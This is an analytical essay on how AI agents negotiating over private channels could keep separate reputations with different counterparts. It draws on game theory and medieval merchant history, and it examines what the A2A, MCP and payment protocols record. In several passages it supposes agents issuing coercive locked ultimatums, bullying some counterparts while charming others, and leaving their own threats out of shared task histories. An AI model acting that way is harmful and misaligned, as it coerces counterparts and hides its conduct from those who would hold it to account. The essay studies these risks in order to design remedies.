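# Shared records of AI agents' dealings with one another and the problem of split reputations

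## How an AI agent can keep a different reputation with each counterpart

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone else, its principal, for example by negotiating a price, buying supplies or handing part of a job to another agent. The other party to a dealing is its counterpart, which can be a person, a company or another agent. When the two communicate over a bilateral channel, a connection whose content only they can read, nobody else learns how the agent behaved. An agent with many counterparts can therefore bully some of them and still keep a good reputation with those it treats reasonably. Shared records of agents' dealings are one possible remedy, though how well they would work depends a good deal on who reads them.

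AI agents already make deals with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which a Claude agent represented each of 69 Anthropic employees. The agents closed 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in after the haggling began. One participant wanted a friendly agent because the buyers were coworkers who might remember a haggler. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) discusses wider future markets, in which agents hire other agents, buy data or computing power, and manage other people's money. A good reputation is valuable there too because it brings in future business, but strangers in such a market don't share an office where word could spread.

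The conduct at issue is aggressive commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a harsh demand or threat so that the other side has to give way. Suppose an airline's agent is negotiating landing fees with an airport's agent. (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes test prompts in which an airline threatens an airport in such a dispute.) The airline's agent announces that it will move every flight elsewhere unless the airport halves its fees, and that its principal has locked this instruction so that nobody can soften it during the talks. Moving the flights would hurt the airline too. But once the airport's agent believes the instruction is locked, it has to choose between half the fees and none, so it does best to accept half.

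### The commitment race worry and the reputation reply

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that moves of this sort could set off a race between agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, since resisting would only leave it worse off. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets most of the gain. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo points out that clock time matters little here, because an agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. So each side has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little,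 and sometimes both sides commit at once. In his example, two very capable AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but have slightly different ideas of which demands count as bullying, and they fall into all-out war when they meet years later. He thought the problem serious enough to work on, though not the default outcome.

The usual reply is that an agent with many future counterparts has a reputation to lose. If the airline's agent becomes known for ultimatums, other airports will ask for guarantees or give their best slots to someone else, and the lost business may outweigh whatever it gained from the first airport. Kokotajlo accepts a version of this argument, writing that in most ordinary situations the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate. In his example, even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money to a bully if that invites much more bullying later.

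However, the lunch money and the landing fees involve different kinds of reputation. The child wants to be known for standing firm, and only the bully who may come back needs to remember that, so a private channel is enough. The airline's agent could lose its reputation for fair dealing, which restrains it only if airports outside the negotiation would hear what it did.

Kokotajlo gives other reasons to expect less from reputation among very advanced AI systems. Their threats could be far more devastating than ours, and they may not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit any weakness they show. He also does not think that repeated dealings settle the matter, and he cites the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory. Roughly, patient players who interact repeatedly can settle into almost any pattern that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could guarantee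 for itself alone, including some patterns that favour whoever committed first.

### Forty counterparts in eight circles

Reputation segmentation occurs when an agent has different reputations with different counterparts because news of its conduct does not pass between them. An invented example shows how this can make harsh demands profitable. Suppose an agent has 40 counterparts in eight circles of five, and news travels freely within each circle but never leaves it. A harsh demand on one counterpart gains the agent 10 units of whatever its principal values. The agent loses 1 unit, through worse terms or lost business, for each other counterpart that hears of the demand. Four others hear, so the agent loses 4 and comes out 6 ahead. It could do this once in every circle, gaining 80 and losing 32, or it could make harsh demands in only one circle and keep a clean reputation in the other seven.

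If all 39 others hear, the same demand gains 10 and costs 39, and it no longer pays. Now add a shared record, and let each of the 39 consult it with probability *c* before dealing with the agent. The expected cost of the demand is 39*c*, so deterrence needs

39*c* ≥ 10, or *c* ≥ 10/39, which is about 26%.

About one counterpart in four has to check the record to deter the agent. This assumes that counterparts can learn of the demand only from the record. If the four in the victim's circle hear anyway, only 6 of the remaining 35 need to check, and the threshold falls to about 17%. The threshold also falls as the number of counterparts grows. An agent with 400 counterparts and no circles is deterred once about 2.5% of them check. Higher stakes raise the threshold. A demand worth 40 leaves the agent better off even if all 39 others hear of it, so no record can deter it. This is a small example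 of Kokotajlo's point about high stakes.

The example also assumes that a counterpart who hears of a harsh demand will punish the agent for it. The counterpart might not, and a visible record may even make an agent's threats more credible.

Medieval merchants faced both problems, news that does not spread and listeners who do not act on it. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) explains merchant guilds as a response to rulers who could not be trusted with foreigners' goods, and Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the history. A ruler could rob one merchant and protect the rest. While trade was small, each merchant's future taxes were worth enough to restrain the ruler. As trade grew, any one merchant's taxes mattered less than the goods he had within the ruler's reach, and a boycott by the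 victim alone no longer deterred the ruler. When news of the abuse stayed within a small circle, a larger boycott also failed, because the number of merchants joining it rose only in proportion to the number abused.

Boycotts sometimes worked without a guild. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, who were Jewish, a tariff of 10 percent instead of the 5 percent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he gave up the extra tariff. The tariff had hit the whole group at once, so every member knew of the offence and had a reason to act. If a ruler mistreated merchants one at a time, they needed an organisation to spread the word and discipline its own members. Discipline mattered because an embargo makes the few merchants who still come more valuable to the ruler, so he can credibly promise to treat them well. An AI agent with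 a bad record could make a similar promise to any counterpart willing to overlook that record.

### Evidence that news has to travel

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, proved a version of this point for a game about help rather than threats. In each round, two agents who will never meet again are paired, and one can give something up to provide the other with a larger benefit. In the next round they swap roles and face new partners. If only the two of them see what happened, refusing to help is the only equilibrium, the only pattern of behavior from which no agent can gain by departing at any stage. If the recipient can broadcast a message about the donor to everyone, helping can also be an equilibrium, provided the game has no known end. A donor who refuses in one round gets no help in the next from agents who have read the message. Helping is therefore worthwhile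 as long as the next round's benefit, discounted for the wait, is at least as large as what the donor gives up now.

Zhu and colleagues then had language models play the game. Four reasoning models never helped without gossip, and helped in 69% to 100% of cases with it. Chat models followed the theory less closely. GPT-4o Mini, for example, helped 36% of the time even without gossip, and 99% with it. Everyone refusing to help is still an equilibrium when there is gossip, so gossip makes helping possible but doesn't guarantee it. Withholding help is also milder than issuing an ultimatum, so gossip may not affect ultimatums to the same degree.

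An older result seems to contradict this. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only their own experience. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating others, and the cheating spreads from partner to partner until it hurts the person who began it. No one needs to know who that was. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, doubts that real communities can rely on this. Any large population will include at least a few irrational people, and once a model allows for them, he argues, enforcement needs sanctions aimed at particular offenders, which require a lot of information and communication. That seems right for AI agents as well. A market whose members responded to each ultimatum by dealing in bad faith with everyone would not last long. A second result in Kandori's paper fits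 shared records better. If each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically, the community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome.

How widely news spreads may also matter less when agents meet most of the others directly. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained simple learning agents in two games and varied how widely the agents shared their opinions of one another. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all do better if everyone cooperates. The 15 agents played in groups of five, reshuffled every round. Cooperation was about 95% whether agents shared opinions with some of the others or with all of them, probably because each agent watched four others per round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the population. In the other game, Harvest,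 agents collect apples on a grid and can exhaust the supply. There, wider sharing led to more sustainable harvesting. Sharing with everyone also made outcomes less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for all the others and struggled to recover.

Segmentation, then, should be worst where an agent has many counterparts and each of them sees little of the rest. Wu and Silva's experiment probably understates the problem, because the training rewarded each agent according to the average opinion that all the others held of it, even in the version of Harvest where nobody shared opinions. An offender in that version lost reward for a bad reputation that its next neighbour might not have known about, a penalty that a real agent with split reputations escapes.

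### Logged, auditable and visible dealings

Observability is how much anyone other than the two parties to a dealing can learn about what happened between them. A dealing can be "on record" in four different senses, and three of them leave split reputations unchanged.

The airline may keep an interaction record of its agent's negotiations, a log of who dealt with whom, when and with what result. The airline can use this log to check what the agent has done in its name, but it can also edit or delete the log. If the airport keeps a log too, each side can hold the other to what it said, and a false account is harder to pass off. But a second airport that is about to negotiate with the same agent has seen neither log.

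A dealing is auditable when an authorised outsider, such as a regulator, can check it later. An audit may lead to a fine, and the prospect of a fine may restrain the agent as well as any reputation would. But this restraint is separate from reputation and depends on how often auditors look and what they can punish. If they keep their findings to themselves, the second airport still enters its talks without knowing what they found.

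An agent's separate reputations join up when future counterparts can see its record before they deal with it. On the marketplace eBay, as Wolitzky describes, a cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, and later buyers who have never met either party can then buy from someone else. Visibility also seems to have some effect on language models. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) told models playing a prisoner's dilemma either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous and would leave no record. Cooperation was 11.6 percentage points higher in reasoning models when the choice was public, and 3.9 points higher in ordinary instruction-tuned models. These were small open-weight models playing single-round games, so they were responding to a sentence in the prompt and never met a future opponent. An agent with real business at stake might respond more strongly, or it might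 make its harsh demands through a channel that the record does not cover.

An auditor can serve the same purpose as a visible record by sharing its findings, such as by publishing the names of agents that made unlawful threats. The second airport then learns what it needs to know without reading anyone's private messages. In the example of the 40 counterparts, private logs kept by one or both sides do not raise *c* above zero, and neither does an audit whose findings the auditor doesn't share.

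## What today's agent protocols record and who can read it

Agent protocols are shared rules that agents use to find each other, exchange messages, and hand over tasks or payments. These protocols already produce many records, but most stay with the company that runs the agent, so a future counterpart cannot check them.

Agent2Agent (A2A), the best-known protocol for handing work from one agent to another, was published by Google in April 2025 and later given to the Linux Foundation. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the current version to March 2026 and says more than 150 organisations support the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026)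 put the figure at over 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. None of these figures measures how often agents deal with one another, because one developer's automated tests can download the same kit hundreds of times, and an organisation can support A2A without its agents ever dealing with a stranger's.

### One negotiation over A2A

Suppose the airline's agent opens its talks over landing fees through A2A. It is the client, which sends requests, and the airport's agent is the server, which answers them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the airport to provide an agent card, a file that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove who they are. Anyone can normally read the card, because new clients need it to find the agent. It has fields for the provider's name and a list of skills, but none for past conduct. The airport can choose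 to sign the card so that readers can check where it came from. It can also show a longer card to callers who log in, and vary what each of them sees.

The airline doesn't need a card, because A2A requires one only from servers. An airport that tried to look up the agent threatening it might therefore find nothing. A2A also has no standard registry of agents to search, as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* notes.

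The airline's agent then logs in and sends a message asking for lower fees. If the airport's agent replies with a single message, A2A creates no lasting object for the exchange. For anything longer, the airport's agent will usually open a task, A2A's unit of work, which has an identifier, a status and room for a history of messages. An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from reading the messages in transit. Both companies have the text and can log it.

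The airport's server keeps the task's history, however, and controls which messages go in. Messages from before the task began may be missing, and the client can't count on finding any particular message there unless the two sides have arranged it separately. This does little harm here, because an airport that receives threats has good reason to keep them. But if the airline ran the server and the airport were the client, the airline could leave out its own ultimatum. The airport could save a copy when the message arrived, but A2A's standard message format has no signature field, so the airport would struggle to prove to a second airport that it hadn't made the message up.

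The task's status would not help the second airport much either. It takes values such as working, input required, completed and rejected, and a task can end as completed whether the airport gave way to a threat or reached a friendly compromise. The agreed fees go into an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output. The specification recommends delivering results as artifacts rather than messages, which is sensible design but makes it easy to keep the fees and discard the negotiation that led to them.

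Suppose the second airport requests past tasks from the first one's server. The server may return only the tasks that the caller is authorized to see. If the caller requests a task that is off limits, the server should respond as it would if the task did not exist, so the second airport can't learn that the negotiation took place. An outsider can see a task only if one of the two parties allows it. Each operator sets its own access rules, so the first airport could open its tasks to an auditor or to other airports. A client can also give the server a web address to which it should send updates about a task, such as an auditor's.

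A2A sets no retention period, so the operator decides how long to keep the data. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the default store for tasks is the computer's working memory, so restarting the program erases them. Developers who want to keep tasks after a restart have to connect a database.

### Hidden reasoning and hidden dealings

One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without having to share their thoughts, plans or tools. Ghumare writes that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but no access to the other agent's memory, model or internal plan.

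Opaque execution hides the airline agent's reasoning from the airport, but not the ultimatum, which the airport has to read before it can give in. Encryption and access rules keep other airports from seeing the ultimatum. The two companies could lift those restrictions and publish every message they exchanged without revealing their agents' reasoning or plans. A reputation for harsh bargaining can rest on the messages and the outcome alone, so opaque execution does little to prevent a shared record.

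It does affect threats in another way. The airport can't inspect the airline's agent to confirm that its instruction is locked, so without other evidence the airport may suspect a bluff. A record of past messages would at least show how often the airline had claimed to be locked in and then backed down.

### Logging is a recommendation

A2A's specification requires developers to use encryption in live systems, authenticate callers and check access on every request. It only recommends logging, which developers may skip for good reason, so a company could keep no record of a negotiation and still comply. The specification recommends that operators log security events such as failed logins, watch for unusual patterns such as a burst of new tasks, and provide audit trails for sensitive operations. An ultimatum from a caller with valid credentials would probably not appear in any of these, unless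 the airport treats fee negotiations as sensitive. The specification also bars credentials and personal data from logs unless the operator needs them and protects them properly.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, which predates version 1.0, recommends thorough logs on both the client's and the server's side, audit trails for events such as the creation of a task, and distributed tracing. In distributed tracing, a request carries an identifier that every system handling it writes into its own log, so that engineers can later join the entries. In principle a trace could join the airline's log to the airport's, but someone would have to collect both, and two companies arguing over fees have little reason to send their logs to the same place. The product in Splunk's *A2A* offers a single trace across several agents, including handoffs between them, which is most useful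 to a company that runs all of the agents itself.

Middlemen can also see information about the exchanges between two agents. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes a system in which agents exchange messages through an event broker, a program that receives each message and passes it on. Identifiers for the user, the client and the trace travel alongside the main text, and the broker can use them without reading that text. Whoever ran such a broker for a whole industry could work out which agents dealt with each other and when, but would have to read the messages to find any threats.

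### What Eon had to add

When Eon, a cloud data company, put A2A into production, it found that the text of an answer was not enough. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant that passes questions to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run in the same service as the assistant, and the assistant reaches three others through A2A.

A2A had no standard place for the assistant to state which person was asking. This mattered because the right answer can depend on who asks, as when "active customer" means different things to different teams. Eon put the user's identity inside the identifier that groups messages into one conversation, and the receiving agent extracted it. Schifter notes that this works because Eon owns both ends. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to set that identifier themselves unless they know how the server will treat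 it.

The answers also arrived without any information about where they came from. The assistant might report that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in the past week, but the reader could not tell which tables the number came from, how fresh they were or what counted as success. Eon wrote an optional extension to A2A that attaches the query, the sources, their freshness and any caveats to the answer. If the attachment is malformed or in a newer format, the receiving agent drops it without warning and still shows the answer.

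A shared record of conduct would need identity and provenance even more than Eon did. If a booking platform's agent negotiates for many airlines, an airport that knows only the platform's service account can't tell which airline asked for an ultimatum, so it can only blame all of them or none. Provenance matters when the airport reports the ultimatum, because others will want to know whether the report rests on the original message or on an agent's summary. Silently dropping a bad attachment makes sense for an assistant that has to answer someone, but it would leave gaps in a record that others rely on.

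Eon also found that a failure at the other end sometimes arrived as an event with no text, which the software left out of what the model saw. The assistant then answered from the information it already had. A history of only what the model saw would have missed the failure. Eon was still using version 0.3 of A2A, which has the same extension mechanism as 1.0. Its case was fairly easy because it ran most of the agents itself. Two companies that distrust each other would have to agree on formats for identity and provenance before either could rely on the other's entries.

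### MCP leaves logging to other software

An agent uses MCP to call a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system. Some of those tools belong to counterparts, so a call can itself be a dealing. MCP has a Logging feature that lets a tool's server send log messages to the agent's side. The July 2026 release deprecated it, so existing uses still work but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) points developers to plain error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces, and allows the feature's removal from July 2027 onward.

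The old feature carried whatever a server chose to report and never amounted to a history of dealings, so the change is not really a retreat from keeping records. The same release settled how a request should carry its trace identifiers. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a call from the application that made it, through the MCP server, to whatever that server calls next. A commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the change as a narrowing of MCP's responsibilities. Operators still keep logs, but each chooses its own software and decides who can read them.

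The release also removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now stands alone and includes the name of the client software that sent it. This helps busy services, since any of their machines can take any request without shared storage. To connect one request with the next, a server has to issue its own handle for the client to send back. A negotiation conducted through MCP will therefore look like a string of unrelated requests unless the operator links them. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, lists the lack of standard audit trails among the problems companies have when they use MCP at scale. It adds that MCP's August 2026 roadmap made agent identity one of five priorities.

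### Signed mandates and public ledgers

Payments tend to leave better evidence because people dispute them. A2A leaves settlement to separate protocols. One of these is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and designed to provide evidence for disputes. In the first design, this evidence consists of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what someone has authorised. An intent mandate sets out what an agent may buy and within what limits. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price, and a payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved. If a customer later denies approving a purchase, the bank can check the signatures instead of choosing between two companies' logs.

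Signatures of this kind would let the airport prove that it did not invent the ultimatum, which it can't do with A2A's messages. But the mandates cover only a narrow set of facts. If the airline pays the halved landing fee under a mandate, the signatures show what it agreed to pay, but not that it threatened to move its flights. The mandates also go to the parties involved in the payment, so other airports don't receive them.

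The payment protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, can leave a record that anyone can read. When an agent asks for something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent resends the request with a signed payment attached. The server, or a service acting for it, checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, typically in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The blockchain is public, so anyone can see the two account addresses, the amount and the time.

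A second airport could read that ledger without anyone's permission, but it would learn little about how the agent behaved. The ledger shows that one address paid another, but not the conversation that led to the price. The airport would need another source to find out who owns the addresses, and an agent can easily start using a new one. Some developers also want to put ratings on public ledgers, which would add judgements about conduct but not proof that those judgements are fair.

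### The model provider's copy

An agent that runs on a hosted language model sends its conversations to the company that provides the model. If the agent negotiates with 40 counterparts, each sees only its own negotiation, but the provider receives the text of all 40 and could in principle notice if the agent bullied some counterparts and charmed the rest.

Providers don't keep that text for long by default. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation gave a standard limit of 30 days for its abuse-detection logs, and approved customers could opt out of having their content stored there. More importantly, counterparts can't consult these logs. Providers do share some other information across company lines. Anthropic, for example, lists more than 950 MCP servers in its directory for Claude and gives their developers a dashboard of usage, errors and delays. The dashboard helps developers find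 out whether a tool works well, but it doesn't show how an agent has treated anyone else.

### Why more logging may not join reputations up

Debugging is probably the strongest everyday reason to keep records. One of Eon's agents worked when an engineer ran it directly but failed after exactly sixty seconds whenever the request went through a gateway, and such failures are hard to trace without logs. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide reports that builders complain about having to reconstruct a single request from several separately monitored layers. Payment disputes and liability are further reasons to keep records. If an agent agrees to a ruinous fee, its principal will want to show what the principal did and did not authorise. The law may also require logs in some fields.

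Storage cost seems a weak reason not to keep a basic record, though it is often given as one. A hypothetical negotiation of 50 messages at 2 kilobytes each takes up 100 kilobytes. A million of those take up 100 gigabytes, which ordinary cloud storage holds for a few dollars a month. Full prompts, files and tool results take up far more room, but a record of who threatened whom doesn't need them. Securing the logs is likely to cost more than storing them, because a leak could reveal the prices and limits of everyone the company deals with.

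Rivalry is a more serious obstacle to sharing records. An airport that published its negotiations with one airline would show every other airline how much it was willing to concede. Vendors of agent software also have a competitive reason to keep their customers' logs inside their own products. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but it doesn't stop either party from logging them or passing them on.

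Private records can satisfy all of these pressures to keep records. Engineers need their own company's logs, a bank needs the signed mandate, and a court can order a company to hand over a log after the event. None of them needs the second airport to see the first airport's dealings before it starts its own talks. Agents will therefore probably leave more and more records of their dealings, while their reputations stay as split as before.

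An A2A server can mark an extension as required on its agent card and reject clients that don't support it, so an airport could make a shared log a condition of connecting to its server. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an extension that adds timestamps to messages and artifacts, and proposed audit standards go much further. But the airport has to be willing to lose the airlines that refuse. A busy hub could probably insist, but a small airport that depends on one airline probably could not, and it is also the easier target for an ultimatum.

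Today, a dealing between agents over A2A or MCP leaves at most two logs by default, one on each side, and neither protocol requires the parties to keep a full record of what they said. If an agent deals with 40 others and bullies some of them, the evidence is scattered among those counterparts. If anyone keeps the logs of all 40 dealings for more than a few weeks, it will usually be the agent's own principal.

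## How much a shared record must hold and who has reason to fill it

An agent's 40 counterparts could pool their logs, but few would agree to it because it would expose everyone's prices. A much smaller record may be enough. Economists who study trade among strangers have found that a short list of offenders can keep people honest if traders consult it and victims report to it, though getting victims to report is harder. Most of their models deal with cheating, so they apply to ultimatums only where a community also treats an ultimatum as an offence.

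### A judge who lists unpaid judgments

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a medieval "law merchant", a judge who settles disputes between traders but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, they earn nothing. No two traders meet twice, and nobody can see how a partner behaved in the past. Without a judge, cheating has no later consequences, so everyone cheats every time.

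The judge adds some steps before and after the trade:

1. Each trader can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each learns whether the other was honest.
3. A victim can appeal to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only after paying for a query in step 1.
4. The judge investigates, without error in the basic model, and awards damages of *J* if the complaint is valid.
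5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs the cheat *f*(*J*), which is at least *J*, because moving assets from one person to another can destroy some of their value.
6. The judge records the judgment if the cheat doesn't pay, and tells anyone who asks about it later.

Traders who follow the system always query, trade honestly with partners who have also queried and have no unpaid judgments, appeal if they are victims, and pay what they owe. For this to last, the damages have to be the right size. They must cost a cheat at least as much as cheating gained, so *f*(*J*) has to be at least *α* − 1. They must also repay the victim for appealing, so *J* has to be at least *C*. But if they are too high, the cheat will walk away from future trade instead of paying. Each future trade earns 1 − *Q*, and *δ* is the value today of one unit earned in the next period, which is close to 1 when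 trade is frequent. All future trade is therefore worth (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*), and *f*(*J*) can't exceed that. A suitable *J* exists exactly when

(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)].

The left side is what a trader loses by leaving a judgment unpaid. The right side is the larger of the gain from cheating and the amount a cheat must give up for the victim to recover the cost of an appeal.

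Suppose that *Q* and *C* are both 0.5, half of any transfer is lost, *α* is 2 and *δ* is 0.67. The left side is 0.5 × 0.67/0.33, or about 1.02. The right side is 1, because *α* − 1 is 1 and *f*(*C*) is also 1 (a cheat has to give up 1 for the victim to receive 0.5). The condition therefore barely holds. If *α* rises to 3, the right side becomes 2 and the condition fails, which means that damages large enough to cancel the gain from cheating would be more than a cheat would pay to keep trading. The system would work again if trade became frequent enough to raise *δ* to 0.8.

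Software should make queries much cheaper than they were for merchants. With *Q* at 0.01 instead of 0.5, the left side is about 2.01, and the system works even when *α* is 3. But free queries would raise it only to about 2.03, so an agent that stood to gain more than that by cheating would still cheat.

The judge's list can be very short. A trader only needs to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment today, not the partner's prices, past partners or old offences that the partner has since paid for. If everyone follows the system, the list is empty. Similarly, a second airport dealing with the airline's agent could rely on a single line stating that the airline owed damages, without reading the first airport's messages. The judge would need to see those messages to decide whether the airline owed damages.

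In the model, traders also have a reason to check the record. In the earlier example, about 26% of an agent's counterparts had to consult it, but each might prefer to leave that to the others. In the model, a trader who skips the query loses the right to appeal, and the partner takes advantage of that. A registry for AI agents could likewise hear complaints only from those who had looked up the other side first.

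A dishonest judge is a bigger problem. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands bribes from honest traders and threatens to report false judgments against them. Traders can resist if they expect that paying once will bring endless demands. They then refuse to pay and skip the query, so the judge loses the fee. In the worked example with *α* at 2, this requires a *δ* of at least 0.75 rather than 0.67. The model doesn't solve what seems to be the hardest case, in which a trader bribes the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment. The principal of a bullying agent would have the same motive, which is one reason to want cryptographic proof of what a log contains.

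The model also covers only one trading centre. Merchants could cheat at a small fair, then return to a larger one where their standing was intact. Competing registries for AI agents could have the same weakness. An agent with an unpaid judgment in one registry would appear to have a clean record in the others, much like the agent that misbehaved in one circle of five and stayed polite in the other seven.

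### Who enforced debts at the Champagne fairs

The Champagne fairs partly inspired the model. They were a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns, and were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Many later writers took the model as evidence that private judges and reputation can support long-distance trade without a state. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, officials who policed the fairs and later heard disputes. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed with them for cases.

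This removes the best-known historical evidence that a list of unpaid judgments can work without force behind it. It matters less for the model, whose judge could be a local official. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that a local lord could appoint one. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal reputation probably played some part. They also suggest that, before 1260, a debtor could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and that for most merchants the lost trade would have cost more than the debt. Merchants in the model make the same comparison, but those who returned to the real fairs faced a court as well as a bad reputation.

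After about 1260 the wardens also pursued debtors who had left, by writing to the authorities where the debtor was and asking them to enforce payment. If the authorities refused, the wardens could ban every merchant under those authorities' jurisdiction. When London's mayor decided that a Florentine merchant owed nothing, the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants, not Florence's. These bans had limited effect. Florence's authorities once stalled the wardens for four years, and merchants from Cahors attended in 1264 despite a ban. A marketplace that controls which agents can trade on it could enforce its own judgments more easily, but it would still depend on other marketplaces to enforce them elsewhere.

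### Blacklists without a judge

Traders might do without a judge if they told each other whom to avoid. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a large population playing a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Players recognise one another and play often, but seldom meet the same partner again. Each player has a small chance of being a "bad type" who always defects. Among so many players, bad types would keep setting off the spreading punishment in Kandori's example, so players have to know whom to punish.

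They can't learn this in time if they communicate only through their moves. A move carries one bit of information, cooperate or defect, while keeping track of *N* players takes roughly *N* bits. The news would therefore take around *N* rounds to arrive, too late for punishment to deter anyone. If partners can talk before they move, they can exchange blacklists, and news spreads exponentially, reaching almost everyone in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of *N*. For 1,000 players who care about roughly the next 100 rounds, punishment after 1,000 rounds would come too late, but news that doubles its audience each round reaches all of them in about ten.

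Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved that the messages must hold enough information to give a yes-or-no verdict on a sizeable share of the population. A list with one bit for each of a million agents takes up 125 kilobytes, so its size is no obstacle.

Simple blacklists break down if a large share of players turn out to be bad types, though this is unlikely. More complicated strategies fix this in theory, but it is hard to imagine a market of real agents settling on them. A common registry seems more practical than blacklists that pass from agent to agent because it gives everyone the same list at once, but someone still has to report the offences.

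### Why a victim might keep quiet

Ali and Miller (2016) showed in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that a victim may do better by staying silent and cheating someone else than by warning others. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a continuing partnership with the other two, and each pair meets at random times. At a meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* takes *a*² from the person making it and gives the partner *a* + *a*². If both make that effort, each gains *a*, but someone who shirks while the other works gains *a* + *a*². More effort benefits both but also makes shirking more tempting. Only the two partners see what happened. They can hide past meetings from the third person but can't invent any.

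Suppose each pair meets at rate *λ*, everyone discounts the future at rate *r*, and the two rates are equal. A pair that relies only on its own relationship can sustain an effort of *λ*/*r*, which is 1. If players had to report every meeting in full, anyone who shirked would lose both partners, and effort could rise to 2*λ*/*r*, which is 2. Ali and Miller use this automatic reporting as their benchmark. With voluntary but honest reports, effort could reach only 1.25, because a shirker might meet the third person before that person had heard about the shirking.

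Now suppose Ann shirks on Bob, and the rule is to shun offenders permanently. If Bob tells Carol, she knows that he no longer works with Ann and so has less to lose by shirking, and she makes an effort of only 1. Working with Carol at that level, now and in the future, is worth 2 to Bob. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 1.25, and he can shirk and gain 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81, so he does better by hiding what Ann did and shirking on Carol. More generally, when reporting is voluntary, permanent shunning supports no more cooperation than each pair could manage without any reports. If software logged each outcome automatically, Bob could not hide what Ann did.

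Forgiveness also encourages reporting. If Ann will be welcome again one day, Bob still has a relationship with her to protect, which gives him a reason to report her and to stay honest himself. The law merchant allows a kind of forgiveness, since a cheat who pays the damages can trade again. A registry that banned agents for life might discourage the reports it needs.

Blacklists may still work. Sugaya and Wolitzky also required honest reporting to be in the players' interest, and still found that cooperation was possible. But they studied very patient players using elaborate strategies, whereas Ali and Miller held patience fixed and asked what simple, permanent shunning could achieve.

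Victims report more readily when they have no chance to cheat. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) models buyers and sellers who talk to others on their own side of the market. If both sides act at once, permanent shunning again supports no extra trade. But if buyers pay first, only sellers can gain by cheating. A buyer can then warn other buyers without losing anyone's trust, and the market can support as much trade as if everyone had to tell the truth. This is encouraging for purchases in which an agent pays before the seller delivers.

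An airport that has given in to an ultimatum probably has reasons to stay silent that these models leave out. Reporting the threat would show other airlines that the airport gives way under pressure. It would also help airports that compete for the same flights. A registry would have to offer the airport something in return, such as damages or access to other airports' reports.

### When an offender can delete the entry

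A victim's report does little good if the offender can get rid of it. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, describes restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews. Pei also cites research on eBay, where only 0.07% of reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied buyers.

In Pei's model, players meet a new random partner each time, and each dealing produces an entry about how the player behaved, which the player can keep or erase. Future partners see the remaining entries, but not how many dealings took place or when. Pei proved that players who live long enough almost never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

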